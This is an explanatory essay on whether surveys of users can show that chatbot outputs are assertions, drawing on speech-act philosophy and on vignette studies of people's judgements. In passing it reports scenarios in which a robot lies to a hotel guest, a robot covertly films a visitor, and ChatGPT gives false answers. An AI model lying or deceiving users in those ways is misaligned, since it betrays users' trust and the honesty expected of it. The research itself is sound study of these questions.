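# Can surveys of users settle whether chatbot outputs are assertions?

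## What is being asked, and how could a survey answer it?

An assertion is the speech act of putting a claim forward as true. People make assertions whenever they state something or tell someone something, from a remark about the weather to a doctor's diagnosis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* notes that a speaker would typically use "There is beer in the fridge" to assert something, and would use slightly different sentences to ask whether there is beer in the fridge, wish that there were, or order somebody to put some there. Philosophers use the term "assertoric force", which goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, for whatever makes an utterance an assertion rather than a question, a joke or a line in a play.

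Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a certain drug is safe with alcohol, and the chatbot answers "Yes". A pharmacist who gave that answer would be asserting that the drug is safe with alcohol. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a computer program built on a large language model, which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and then adjust so that its replies are useful. Philosophers disagree about whether such a program asserts anything. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, use the name "Thesis of Chatbot Assertion" for the view that chatbots can assert and that some of their current output qualifies. They favour an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", modelled on the speech of toddlers. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reject the thesis for current systems.

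Whether a chatbot's outputs are assertions affects whether it can be called honest or a liar, because lying is usually understood to require an assertion. Anthropic, which develops Claude, applies its honesty norms for the chatbot to "sincere assertions", which exclude, for example, a persuasive essay that a user requested. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detection, defines a lie as a statement that the assistant believes to be false. If the "Yes" is not an assertion, a false "Yes" is a different kind of fault, more like a wrong reading on a thermometer.

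Knowing what the "Yes" means does not settle whether it is an assertion. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that when Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true. They explicitly set aside whether Claude itself means anything by it, since on their view a system can produce meaningful language without a mind or intentions. So the "Yes" could be false, even dangerously so, without anybody having asserted it. People often utter meaningful sentences without asserting them, as when someone tests a microphone by saying, truly, "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad", an example from Williams and Bayne.

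The definition in the opening sentence also leaves the case open. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, guesses and conjectures also present something as true. An obsolete label on a bottle does too, in a weak sense. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, adds the condition that whoever asserts a claim commits to its truth by explicitly presenting it as true. This makes the definition more precise, but it turns the dispute about chatbots into one about whether a program can take on a commitment.

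### Words, act and effect

The standard tools for this dispute come from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguishes three things a speaker does at once in *How To Do Things with Words*. The locutionary act is uttering certain words with a certain sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does *in* saying them, such as warning, promising or stating. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about *by* saying them, through their effects on the hearer's feelings, thoughts or actions. In Austin's example, a man says "Shoot her!" (locution), thereby urges someone to shoot her (illocution), and persuades him to do it (perlocution).

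The pharmacist's "Yes" divides the same way. The pharmacist utters the word, and the customer's question determines what it is about. In uttering it, the pharmacist tells the customer that the drug is safe with alcohol. By uttering it, the pharmacist reassures the customer, who has wine with dinner. Austin's list of illocutionary acts includes answering a question and giving information or an assurance, so telling the customer that the drug is safe counts as an illocutionary act.

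Even if the chatbot's "Yes" has its ordinary meaning, as Stone and Stojnić hold, and the user believes it and has the wine, it is still open whether anyone has made an assertion. The user's belief cannot settle this. Austin observes that we can settle whether a man was arguing without considering whether he convinced anyone. Likewise, a customer who distrusts the pharmacist has still heard an assertion. People can also come to believe something that nobody asserted. Austin describes a speaker who convinces a hearer that a woman is an adulteress merely by asking whether the handkerchief in a certain man's bedroom was not hers.

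People also learn from things that do not speak. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) borrows a distinction between informants, who tell people things, and indicators, from which people can read information. It suggests that language models may be like reliable clocks. A user who has found a chatbot mostly right about drugs could believe the "Yes" the same way he believes a clock.

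This affects how a survey should be worded. "Would you believe the answer?" and "Would you act on it?" are about perlocutionary effects. "Did the chatbot tell the user that the drug was safe?" is closer to what the survey needs to find out, because it is about the act. Austin did think that an illocutionary act depends partly on the hearer, since it fails unless the hearer grasps what kind of act it is meant to be (he called this uptake). But a hearer can recognise a statement as a statement without believing it.

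Critics of Austin's scheme have mostly targeted the distinction between locution and illocution. *Austin vs. Searle on locutionary and illocutionary acts* (2024) reports that philosophers have often rejected this distinction under the influence of John Searle's objections. The distinction between illocution and perlocution, which separates asserting from convincing, is widely accepted.

### Users, words and the thing itself

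Suppose a survey asks whether the chatbot told the user that the drug was safe, and most participants say that it did. A "yes" can reflect how users take the output, which is a question of psychology, or what the words "say", "tell" and "assert" mean, which is a question about English. It can also reflect whether the output is an assertion, which is a question about the output itself that facts about psychology and English may not settle.

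People use the word "say" broadly, as when a clock says that it is noon or a sign says that the shop is closed. Stone and Stojnić discuss a column in which the journalist Ezra Klein reports that GPT-5 "found" him almost a dozen holiday camps for his children, all of them real. They point out that people also write "the test found", and that Klein's story depends on the idea that the names in the output matched actual camps. He credits the output with reference and truth, but the passage doesn't show whether he takes GPT-5 to have asserted anything.

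"Tell" and "assert" can also differ in meaning. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill says that the station is closed without noticing that Lisa has left the room. He has failed to tell Lisa, though one may say that he still asserted it. Two survey items about the same utterance could therefore get different answers, both of them correct. Philosophers may also use "assertion" more narrowly than the public does. Almotahari uses it for one particular way of passing on knowledge, in which a speaker gives his word to a partner in a joint inquiry, and grants that others might use the term for a wider range of declarative speech. He denies that present-day language models can assert, but a participant who ticks "asserted" may have the wider sense in mind and so may not be contradicting him.

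Participants who give the same answer may also have different attitudes. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) argues that when people call chatbots conscious, the same sentence can express pretence, ordinary belief or delusion. The same caution applies to surveys about assertion. Of three participants who agree that the chatbot "told" the user something, one may be seriously classifying the output as an assertion, another may be speaking as people do when they say a clock "tells" the time, and a third may be playing along. Mallory (2023) bases a theory on this third possibility in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*.

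Butlin and Viebahn argue that a system can assert only if it produces outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and only if the agents it deals with can sanction it. They think that some fine-tuned models may meet the first requirement, but that these models still fail the second. Neither requirement concerns what users call the output. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, even a unanimous survey would not change their verdict.

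### The argument under test

To get from what users think to what the chatbot did, one needs an argument of roughly this form:

1. Under suitable conditions, most users construe the chatbot's "Yes" as an assertion that the drug is safe with alcohol.
2. Whatever most users construe as an assertion under suitable conditions is an assertion.
3. So the chatbot's "Yes" is an assertion that the drug is safe with alcohol.

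The conclusion follows from the premises. The general premise in the middle, which links "people take it to be an assertion" to "it is an assertion", is the *bridge principle*, and whether the argument succeeds depends almost entirely on whether that principle is true.

Survey data of this kind, or folk construal data, support only the opening premise, that users construe the "Yes" as an assertion. A larger sample, better questions and participants from more countries would make that premise more certain, but they would not make the bridge principle any more likely to be true. Asking participants about the bridge principle itself would not help either. If most of them accepted it, the survey would show only that most people accept it, and inferring that it is true would require another principle of the same sort.

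The principle needs the phrase "under suitable conditions". Williams and Bayne imagine ants that happen to trace a sentence about N'Djamena in the sand. A crowd of walkers who took it for someone's message would be wrong, so the principle must at least exclude people who don't know where the words came from. It seems reasonable to require that users know they are dealing with a program, pay attention and are not joking. It is harder to say how much they must know about how the program works. A strict requirement would probably exclude most of the people a survey reaches. But if "suitable" meant "such that users get it right", the principle would be true by definition and wouldn't help settle whether chatbot outputs are assertions.

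The principle also applies in only one direction. If the survey had found that most users do *not* take the "Yes" for an assertion, it would not follow that the "Yes" wasn't one. That conclusion requires the converse principle, that *only* what users construe as an assertion is one, and someone could consistently accept either principle and reject the other.

Few philosophers state the bridge principle outright, though some come close. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that people must attribute speech acts to the chatbots themselves to make sense of their dealings with them. This claim about what people need to do is stronger than a claim about what most people do, but neither shows by itself that chatbot outputs are assertions. The paper also acknowledges, but does not favor, the view that chatbots do not produce real speech and that people do not yet have language for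 what they produce.

Freiman and Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. In both cases, the announcement has the same function, passengers gain knowledge from it in the same way, and they have the same experience of hearing it. Surveys could provide evidence about the last of these similarities, and perhaps a little about the others. But someone who thinks an utterance's force depends on the speaker will reply that the two cases differ in something about the speaker that passengers can't observe.

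Williams and Bayne make a more modest use of ordinary practice. Researchers worry that chatbots "hallucinate", that is, output falsehoods presented as facts, but they worry much less about falsehoods in a short story that the user requested. The worry about hallucination presupposes that some outputs present things as facts. Williams and Bayne say that such observations do not prove the Thesis of Chatbot Assertion, but they ask anyone who rejects it to explain why it seems true. Folk construal data can support the same demand without any bridge principle, though a good explanation of why the thesis seems true would meet it.

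### What the data could be data about

Survey results could bear on the conclusion in at least three ways, each requiring different premises. The argument above allows for only one of them.

How users construe the "Yes" might be part of what *makes* it an assertion. Being in fashion, for example, consists in being worn and admired, so a survey of which hats people wear and admire directly measures which hats are in fashion. If assertoric force similarly depends on audiences, or on the conventions of a community, then some version of the bridge principle is true and a survey measures part of what is in dispute.

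Alternatively, the construal might be *evidence* of a further fact. Complaints that milk smells off do not make it sour, but they are a good reason to think that it is. The weaker bridge principle is that what most users take for an assertion probably is one, unless there is reason to think that their usual cues have misled them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the surface properties of assertion, by which a competent speaker can recognize one (the indicative mood, for instance), from the deep properties that make an utterance an assertion. In human speech the two mostly go together, so hearers can usually rely on the surface properties. Chatbot users may be misled, because chatbot outputs have the surface properties but may lack the deep ones. Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, describes the tension between how well such systems converse and how little in their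 design suggests beliefs or intentions.

The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. Williams and Bayne note that people rely on chatbots as they do only because the outputs are informative often enough. The habit of treating a "Yes" as information is thus some evidence that the output has the function of informing, which is relevant to the first of Butlin and Viebahn's requirements. If a theory of assertion requires a belief or intention behind the word, the habit is much weaker evidence about that.

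Finally, the answers might be evidence of what our *concept* of assertion is, as a lexicographer's quotations are evidence of how people use a word. Philosophers make claims about this concept without surveying anyone. Bernard Williams, for example, wrote in 1973 that it is bound up with deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. If participants count the chatbot's "Yes" as an assertion but deny that the chatbot decides or believes anything, that would be evidence against Williams's claim, at least as a claim about the concept most people share. If they also credit the chatbot with decisions and beliefs, their answers would fit his claim, and whether the "Yes" falls under the concept would depend on whether they are right about the chatbot. Researchers can't distinguish these two outcomes if they ask only about assertion.

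Even a clear survey result about people's concept of assertion might not show what assertion is. Almotahari compares assertion to gold. People may call an alloy "gold" if most of it is gold, but he says we can't draw conclusions about the nature of gold directly from observations about impure gold. He thinks we should look at the clearest successful cases of assertion, such as a pharmacist who knows the answer to a customer's question and gives it. On this view, if ordinary speakers called a chatbot's "Yes" an assertion, that would not show that it is the same kind of thing as the pharmacist's answer.

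## What have studies of ordinary people found so far?

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have asked ordinary people directly whether a chatbot asserted, stated or claimed something. The nearest evidence comes from vignette studies, in which participants read a short story and answer questions about it. Most of these are about lying, knowledge or deception, and the best documented ones feature an imaginary robot. Anyone using them as evidence therefore has to justify the inference from "people say that the robot lied" to "people take a chatbot's 'Yes' as an assertion" before applying the bridge principle.

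### The robot at the reception desk

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested whether people call a robot a liar as readily as they call a human one. He recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. He excluded those who failed an attention check or a comprehension question, answered the main task in under ten seconds, or were not native English speakers, which left 333 participants.

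Each participant read one version of a story about Ken, who works at the reception desk of a London hotel. For some participants, Ken was an experienced employee. For the others, he was a sophisticated robot that ran on AI and could make its own decisions. Ken knows that the manager, Mary, does paperwork in her office on Monday afternoons and doesn't want to be disturbed. One Monday a guest asks to speak to her. Ken thinks that Mary is in her office, but he answers, "The manager is currently not in the hotel." In one variant Mary is in her office, so the answer is false. In the other she has just gone out on errands, so the answer is true, though Ken doesn't know that.

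Participants then said whether Ken lied, whether he intended to deceive the guest and whether he actually deceived the guest, each time with a yes or a no. These are the shares who said yes:

| | Human, false answer | Robot, false answer | Human, true answer | Robot, true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Ken intended to deceive | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| Ken actually deceived | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

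Kneer gives the figures for lying in his text. The other two rows follow, with rounding, from the regression coefficients he published.

When the answer was false, people called the robot a liar exactly as often as the human and blamed the two about equally. The result is less clear for answers that were accidentally true. In that case, 75% called the human a liar and 64% called the robot one. Kneer found that this difference was not statistically significant, but only 143 people read those versions. If about half of them read about the robot, the data are consistent with anything from no difference to a gap of about 25 points. Significantly fewer people thought the robot intended to deceive (78%, compared with 97% for the human), and Kneer suggests that this may explain why somewhat fewer called the robot a liar when its answer was true.

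Kneer published these results on 4 October 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few of his participants are likely to have had a long conversation with a program that answered fluently on any topic, so they had to imagine a robot like Ken. People who have since used chatbots every day might find it more natural to say that a program lied. They might also attribute a false answer to malfunction, because they have seen chatbots make so many mistakes in confident language. Kneer called for replications in other settings and for laboratory experiments with real robots. Since then, nobody appears to have published a replication with a chatbot in Ken's place.

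There is some reason to expect that people's answers would change with the few words a vignette uses to introduce a robot. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that videos about language models changed which mental capacities people attributed to them, and a follow-up with 604 participants replicated the finding.

### What the story takes for granted

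The larger problem with Kneer's experiment is that its story presupposes much of what philosophers dispute about chatbots. In the story, Ken "knows" when Mary does her paperwork and "thinks" that she is in her office. Participants who doubt that any machine can think have to set that doubt aside to follow the story. So the result shows only that most people would call a robot a liar if it had these thoughts and gave this answer.

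Even someone who thinks that assertion requires beliefs could answer that the robot Ken lied and still deny that ChatGPT has ever lied or asserted anything, since nobody has stipulated what ChatGPT thinks. The experiment shows that most people don't reserve the word "lie" for humans, but it leaves open whether users think actual chatbots have whatever lying requires.

The story never states outright that Ken intends to deceive the guest, so participants had to infer it from what he thinks and says. When Ken's answer was false, they inferred it for the robot as often as for the human. When his answer was true, almost everyone still attributed an intention to deceive to the human, but about a fifth did not attribute one to the robot. The robot and the human have the same thoughts in the story, so some participants evidently didn't treat the robot's thoughts just like a person's.

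The questionnaire also presupposed that the robot says things. To check comprehension, Kneer asked participants whether what Ken "said" was true or false, and he excluded anyone who answered wrongly. He writes that artificial agents clearly can utter propositions and that these can be false. This is fairly safe as a claim about sentences and their meanings, and Stone and Stojnić would accept something like it. But participants who thought the robot had produced a false sentence without telling anyone anything could not say so.

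A user who asks the chatbot about the drug sees only the word "Yes" on a screen. He isn't told that the chatbot thinks the drug is dangerous, or that it thinks anything at all. A vignette about this case would therefore have to leave out verbs like "know" and "think" and let participants decide whether they apply. Researchers could also test a version that includes these verbs. If many more participants spoke of lying or telling in response to that version, that would suggest that the wording of Kneer's story produced part of his result.

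### From lying to asserting

Even if a new study got Kneer's figures for a real chatbot, without stipulating its thoughts, it would still be a study of lying. If lying is by definition asserting what one believes to be false, everyone who says that the chatbot lied is committed to saying that it asserted something, but ordinary speakers seem to use the word "lie" more broadly than that.

Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, found that people call some insincere questions lies, namely those with a presupposition that the speaker believes is false and wants to get across. Ken might have asked the guest, for instance, "Do you know why the manager left so early?" Participants still called such questions lies when they could classify them as misleading or deceiving instead, and they judged some commands, exclamations and expressions of a wish the same way. None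 of these would normally count as an assertion.

*Is Lying Bound to Commitment?* reports an experiment with 300 participants, which found that people think it possible to lie by implying something without saying it, and even by an action without words. On this usage, Ken could perhaps have lied by hanging an "Out" sign on Mary's door. So when an ordinary participant says "the robot lied", this does not entail that the robot asserted something.

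The criteria for lying that Kneer takes from earlier research support the same conclusion. In 1981 Coleman and Kay proposed that a typical lie is false, that the speaker believes it is false and that the speaker intends to deceive. Their participants gave most weight to what the speaker believed and least to whether the claim was false. Someone could judge that the robot Ken's answer met all three criteria without considering what kind of speech act it was.

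Kneer's figures are still relevant to assertion. Ken gave his answer in a plain declarative sentence, in reply to a request, and it's hard to see what participants who thought he was lying could have taken it for other than an assertion. *Is Lying Bound to Commitment?* also found that people's judgements about lying closely follow how far they think the speaker has committed himself to the false claim. If the same is true for robots, most of Kneer's participants saw the robot as committed to the claim that Mary was out. Marsili defines assertion in terms of commitment, so on his definition that is close to seeing the robot's answer as an assertion. The inference is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested whether judgements about lying and commitment are linked in this way for machines.

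### Do people mean it literally?

People say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold without meaning that it has a mind. Kneer's participants may have been speaking in the same way when they said that a robot lied. In an earlier experiment, Stuart and Kneer (2021, *Guilty Artificial Minds*) looked for this kind of loose talk about knowledge, but not about lying.

They recruited 614 people, also on Mechanical Turk, and analysed the answers of 513. The participants read about Jarvis, who manages the potato fields of a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence". In the story, Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't, and either many people fell ill or heavy rain washed the danger away.

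After some questions about blame, participants saw four sentences on one screen. These said that Jarvis knew that the groundwater would be polluted, that he "knew" it (in scare quotes), that he had information that it would be, and that he was aware of it. Participants rated their agreement with each sentence from 1 to 7. Stuart and Kneer reasoned that, given these alternatives, people who speak loosely about robots would agree less with the plain "knew" for the robot and prefer the scare quotes or the talk of information. The ratings showed no significant evidence that people preferred different wordings for the robot than for the human or the company (p = .390).

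In his paper on lying, Kneer sums this up by saying that most people refused to downgrade the robot's knowledge to a metaphorical kind. The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, because participants could agree with all of the sentences at once. Anyone who knows that the water will be polluted also has information that it will be, so participants could consistently give both sentences high ratings.

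It is also doubtful that participants understood the scare quotes as Stuart and Kneer intended. Participants had read that the human Jarvis knew about the pollution, so if they took the scare quotes to mean "not really", they should have objected to them in his case. But the wording made only a small difference overall, and that difference did not vary reliably between humans and robots. Many participants probably overlooked the quotation marks or took them for emphasis. If so, the item could not have detected loose talk about the robot either. Participants had also read that the robot "knows", so those who agreed that it "knew" may only have been showing that they had read the story carefully.

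Stuart and Kneer meant the experiment to count against the idea that people understand robots as they do fictional characters. It seems a weak test of that too, since readers of a novel don't put "knows" in scare quotes when they describe the heroine. The experiment does offer modest evidence that people feel no strong urge to correct "knew" to "had information" when a story is about a robot.

One of its side results may matter more for future surveys about assertion. When the pollution made people ill, participants were less willing to say that the robot had known about it than that the human had. This difference disappeared when the rain prevented any harm, although the robot had the same information in both cases. Stuart and Kneer tentatively favour the explanation that, after a disaster, people look for a human who is really responsible and so play down the robot's part. The effect needs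 caution, because the overall analysis of the knowledge ratings found no significant interaction between the type of agent and the outcome. But the same thing could happen with the drug, even though the outcome can hardly affect whether the chatbot told the user anything. Participants might say that the chatbot "told" the user that the drug was safe if he wakes up with a headache, but hesitate to say so if he dies, because they want the company to answer for his death.

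People have been much less willing to ascribe mental states to machines in scenarios that don't involve harm. Kneer describes an experiment that he and Mikalonytė published in 2021 as *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Art?*. Participants were willing to call a painting art when an artificial agent had made it. They were unwilling to say that the agent had wanted to make a painting, believed it was making one or made it intentionally, and they did not think such agents could be artists. Kneer concludes that what people ascribe to machines depends on context.

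The experiment on art suggests that people might classify a machine's product as they would a human's, yet deny that the machine did what a human maker would have done. The experiments on lying could not reveal this possibility. Someone who calls a painting art but denies that the machine that made it is an artist might also call the chatbot's "Yes" a false statement but deny that the chatbot stated anything. "Was this a statement?" and "Did the chatbot state this?" sound like the same question, but people could answer them differently, so a survey that asked only one could be misleading.

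The form of the question has affected people's answers elsewhere too. Kneer cites a study by Banks in which people inferred robots' mental states much as they do humans' in standard psychological tests, but were unwilling to say explicitly that the robots had minds. Survey respondents may likewise be more willing to agree that a chatbot "told" the user something than that it is a speaker who can tell people things.

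### Deception by robots and chatbots

More recent studies have moved from lying to deception in general, which is further from assertion. According to Brewer Gillham's *Robots that lie* (2024), Andres Rosero and colleagues gave each of 498 participants one of three stories. In one, a robot that cares for a woman with Alzheimer's disease says that her late husband will soon be home. In another, a shop robot complains of pain while moving furniture, although it feels none. In the third, a robot that cleans a house films a visitor who is unaware of the camera.

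Participants found the cleaning robot the most deceptive of the three and disapproved of it most, although, as far as the story goes, it says nothing. They approved most of the robot carer, which says something plainly false, because they thought it spared the patient unnecessary pain. So ratings of deceptiveness can't stand in for judgements about assertion, because they were highest for a robot that isn't described as saying anything.

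Rosero's team also asked whether anyone else was responsible. When participants found a deception unacceptable, they tended to blame the robot's developers or owners. This might mean that people see such a robot as a device through which others deceive. If they see chatbots the same way, they may agree that the user "was told" that the drug was safe but mean that the company, rather than the chatbot, told him. Kneer's question about Ken did not distinguish these two readings, and neither would a survey that asked only whether the user had been told.

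In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues studied how people perceive false, inaccurate or misleading information from ChatGPT. They count all such output as "banal" deception, whatever its cause. An article or a map can be misleading in this sense, so a participant can agree that ChatGPT's output was deceptive without thinking that ChatGPT asserted it.

In one experiment in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), participants chose which of two ChatGPT answers they preferred. Both answers were about a recent event that the program had no information about, but one included an admission that it might not know, while the other gave false information. In a further experiment, participants also judged whether a particular sentence from the answer was true or false. Both tasks are closer to real use than the stories about Ken and Jarvis. But participants who picked an answer were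 choosing between products, and people can judge whether a sentence is true without caring whether anybody has asserted it, as they do when marking a true-or-false quiz.

### The same answer at the airport

If people held a chatbot to the rules that govern assertions, that would be better evidence that they treat its outputs as assertions. Kneer has studied these rules among humans, for example in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (2021). He now leads an international project that extends the question to machines, Norms of Assertion in Linguistic Human-AI Interaction (NIHAI), which runs from 2025 to 2028, according to the University of Zurich. According to the University of Graz's project page, the researchers plan to examine what people in several languages and cultures expect of conversational AI and how they react when a system breaks the rules.

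In a preliminary study described in a University of Graz news item, more than 3,000 participants imagined asking at an airport counter which gate their flight to Paris leaves from and getting the answer "Gate 42". The person at the counter might be guessing, rightly or wrongly, or he might know the gate for certain. He might also say 42 because the flight normally leaves from there, which is a good reason, though the answer could still be wrong.

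Most participants disapproved of guessing, even when the guess was right. They rated the answer based on knowledge as successful communication, and they also accepted the answer based on the usual gate, even if it was false, because the person had a good reason for it. According to Kneer, people accepted only correct and truthful information as successful when a chatbot was at the counter.

This result may mean that people see the chatbot as an asserter under an especially strict rule, or that they don't see it as an asserter. We excuse a person who had good grounds for a false answer because we judge him as someone who was trying to get it right, but we don't excuse even a well-made clock for showing the wrong time. If people want only the correct gate from a chatbot, they may be judging it as they judge a departure board. They might also believe that a chatbot has access to the airport's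 data, and so has no excuse for relying on what is usual. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, because the news item gives neither percentages nor the exact wording of the question, and "successful communication" is not the same as proper assertion.

The project's other results are only indirectly relevant to the question. HERA's *NIHAI*, a summary of the project by one of its funders, lists four finished papers, on moral trade-offs, trust, harm to chatbot users and the concept of fake news. The paper on trade-offs is a reason for caution about Kneer's hotel experiment. Participants were more likely to prefer the fair option to the one with the greatest overall benefit when an AI system was choosing than when a human was. People who judge humans and machines alike when they lie may therefore still judge them differently in other respects.

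The same summary lists several empirical studies in preparation that compare the norms of assertion for chatbots and human conversation partners, and a paper under review on "simulated assertions". These may come closer to a direct test. The project held a conference on AI assertion in Graz in June 2025. Whether language models can make assertions at all was still an open question in its call for papers on PhilEvents.

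A direct test would be fairly easy to set up. Participants could read a real exchange about the drug, learn that the answer came from a chatbot and say whether the chatbot told the user that the drug was safe. Other participants could read the same "Yes" from a pharmacist, or find it in the column "Safe with alcohol?" of a printed table. The researchers would need to keep all three sources equally reliable, as NIHAI's study of trust did when it compared an AI system with a human expert. The table is the most important comparison for interpreting the results, because if nearly as many people said that it had "told" the user that the drug was safe, a high figure for the chatbot would mostly reflect how broadly people use the verb "tell".

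## Does it depend on how the audience takes it?

A test with the chatbot, the pharmacist and the printed table would show how people take the "Yes". It would also be evidence about the output itself if hearers help to determine what a speaker has done. Austin thought they do, and made uptake, the hearer's understanding of an utterance's force, a condition of illocutionary acts. On his view, a lifeguard who shouts "Shark!" at swimmers who think he is joking has tried to warn them but has not warned them.

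P. F. Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, asked what a hearer understands when he grasps the force of an utterance. He answered that, for everyday acts such as telling and warning, the hearer recognises a certain kind of intention, which Strawson took from Paul Grice's account of meaning. So a hearer who understands a warning learns something that was already true of the speaker. Strawson also weakened Austin's claim, concluding only that speakers normally *aim* at uptake, because a man can leave his house to his niece in a will that nobody ever reads.

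We can separate three theses. According to the *necessity thesis*, an utterance is an assertion only if its audience takes it as one. According to the *sufficiency thesis*, whatever an audience takes as an assertion is one. According to the *fixing thesis*, when somebody has performed a speech act, the audience's response determines which kind it is, such as an order or a request.

The sufficiency thesis is a version of the bridge principle, so if it is true, a survey of users can settle whether the "Yes" is an assertion. The fixing thesis lets a survey settle almost as much, but only if the chatbot performs speech acts at all, which is part of the dispute. The necessity thesis is a form of the converse principle, so it could only help a survey show that the "Yes" is *not* an assertion. If everyone took the "Yes" as an assertion, it would meet a necessary condition for being one, but it might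 still not be one.

Uptake is usually defined as the audience's *recognition* of a speech act, which can make the sufficiency thesis look truer than it is. People can recognise an assertion only if there is one, so uptake in this sense trivially guarantees an assertion. The thesis is interesting only if uptake means that people *take* the output to be an assertion. Surveys measure this, and people may be wrong about it.

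### Speakers whom nobody understands

Philosophers have debated the necessity thesis mainly in connection with pornography. In *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993), Rae Langton argued that pornography can silence women even when it leaves them free to speak. If a man has learned to hear a woman's "No" as part of a game, she may say it and mean it but still fail to refuse, because he doesn't recognise it as a refusal. Langton compares her to an actor in one of Donald Davidson's examples, who sees a real fire in the theatre and shouts "Fire!" from the stage. The audience thinks the shout is part of the play, and the more desperately he insists, the better they think he is acting.

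Jennifer Hornsby, who defended the argument with Langton in *Free Speech and Illocution* (1998), explains such failures by a lack of "reciprocity", the readiness of people who share a language to recognise what others are trying to do with their words. Where people have this readiness, a speaker who tries to tell someone something needs little more to succeed than for the listener to recognise the attempt.

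In *Freedom of Speech Acts?* (1995), Daniel Jacobson objected that the argument has an unacceptable consequence. If the woman has not refused, it seems that a man who then has sex with her has not ignored a refusal, and so perhaps has not raped her. Hornsby and Langton replied that rape depends on the absence of consent, and a woman whose attempt to refuse fails has not consented.

Alexander Bird (2002), in *Illocutionary Silencing*, rejected the necessity thesis. He argued that the woman does refuse, whether or not the man realises it, and that illocutionary acts in general don't need uptake. Ordinary cases give him some support. A tenant who writes to decline a new lease seems to have declined it even if the landlord takes the letter for a joke.

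Bird's position is more convincing for assertion than for warning. People assert things in diaries, and when Lisa had left the room and Bill said that the station was closed, he asserted it without telling her. The necessity thesis is more plausible for telling, because telling requires someone who is told. If it holds for telling, a user who takes the "Yes" for a string of predicted text hasn't been told anything. But if the drug then harms him, the company may still have done something wrong, by the same reasoning that Hornsby and Langton used against Jacobson.

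### Hearers who change the act

Other philosophers think hearers do more than make an act succeed or fail. Marina Sbisà (2009), in *Uptake and Conventionality in Illocution*, argues that illocutionary acts change what people are entitled or obliged to do. A promise to come, for instance, obliges the speaker to come. Such changes exist only because the people concerned agree, usually without saying so, that they do. The hearer's response is part of this agreement, which can lapse if it turns out to have been flawed.

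In *Performative Force, Convention, and Discursive Injustice* (2014), Quill Kukla describes Celia, a manager in a factory where nearly all the workers are men. Celia is entitled to give orders, and she uses the words and tone that managers use to give them. But the workers treat her orders as requests, which they are free to turn down. Kukla concludes that Celia has in fact made requests, although she intended to give orders and did everything that should have been needed to give them.

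Lucy McDonald (2021), in *Your Word Against Mine*, distinguishes two roles that uptake can play. On a "ratification" theory, the speaker settles which act she might be performing, and the hearer can only make that act succeed or fail. On a "constitution" theory, the hearer's response settles which act it is. Langton's argument about refusal needs only a ratification theory, but Kukla's claim about Celia needs a constitution theory.

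One objection to the constitution theory starts from Celia's own complaint. She would presumably say, "I gave you an order and you treated it as a request." If Kukla is right, she gave no order, and the workers were free to refuse, as anyone is when asked a favour. Kukla can reply that Celia was entitled to have her words count as an order and that the workers took this away from her. Celia's complaint and Kukla's reply both make sense of the injustice, so the example doesn't settle which theory is correct.

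Either way, Celia's case doesn't settle whether a chatbot performs speech acts at all, because everyone agrees that Celia performed one and the only dispute is over which kind. If users take the chatbot's "Yes" as a statement about the drug and not as a recommendation to drink, the fixing thesis implies that it is a statement, provided that it is a speech act. A philosopher who thinks that the "Yes" is no more a speech act than a thermometer reading is can therefore accept everything that Kukla says about Celia.

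If asserting something makes the speaker answerable for it, as on Sbisà's account, somebody has to be able to answer. A chatbot will usually give reasons when asked, but it is much less clear that it can *owe* them to the user. If users hold the company answerable instead, their agreement might create an obligation for the company, and the "Yes" would then be the company's assertion.

### A parrot, a sleep-talker and an actor

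The sufficiency thesis would make all these complications unnecessary, but it faces simple counterexamples. A guest hears a voice in the next room say "It's raining" and picks up an umbrella, then discovers that the voice belongs to a parrot. She will say that she *thought* someone had told her it was raining. But if taking an utterance as an assertion were enough to make it one, she would have nothing to correct.

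A defender can limit the thesis to hearers who know where the words come from. This excludes both the guest and the walkers who misread the ants' tracks, but still covers people who know they are using a chatbot.

In the harder case, a household knows everything about the parrot and still insists that the bird is *stating* that it is raining. The defender could say that the bird really is making a statement to them, which few people will accept, or that they are confused about parrots. But if they can be confused even when they know all the facts, so can chatbot users, and the survey no longer settles whether chatbot outputs are assertions.

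Sleep-talkers show that it isn't enough to limit the thesis to human speakers. Suppose a man mutters "I sold the car" in his sleep, and his wife, who thinks he is awake, is annoyed that he never asked her. He knows the language, and the sentence may even be true. Once she learns that he was asleep, she may still suspect that he has sold the car, but she is unlikely to say that he told her so. Someone who follows Sbisà could reply that his words counted as an assertion until the discovery undid the agreement between them. That is reasonable, but a survey would then have to measure how people take an utterance once they know the relevant facts, and their first reaction may be no guide to that.

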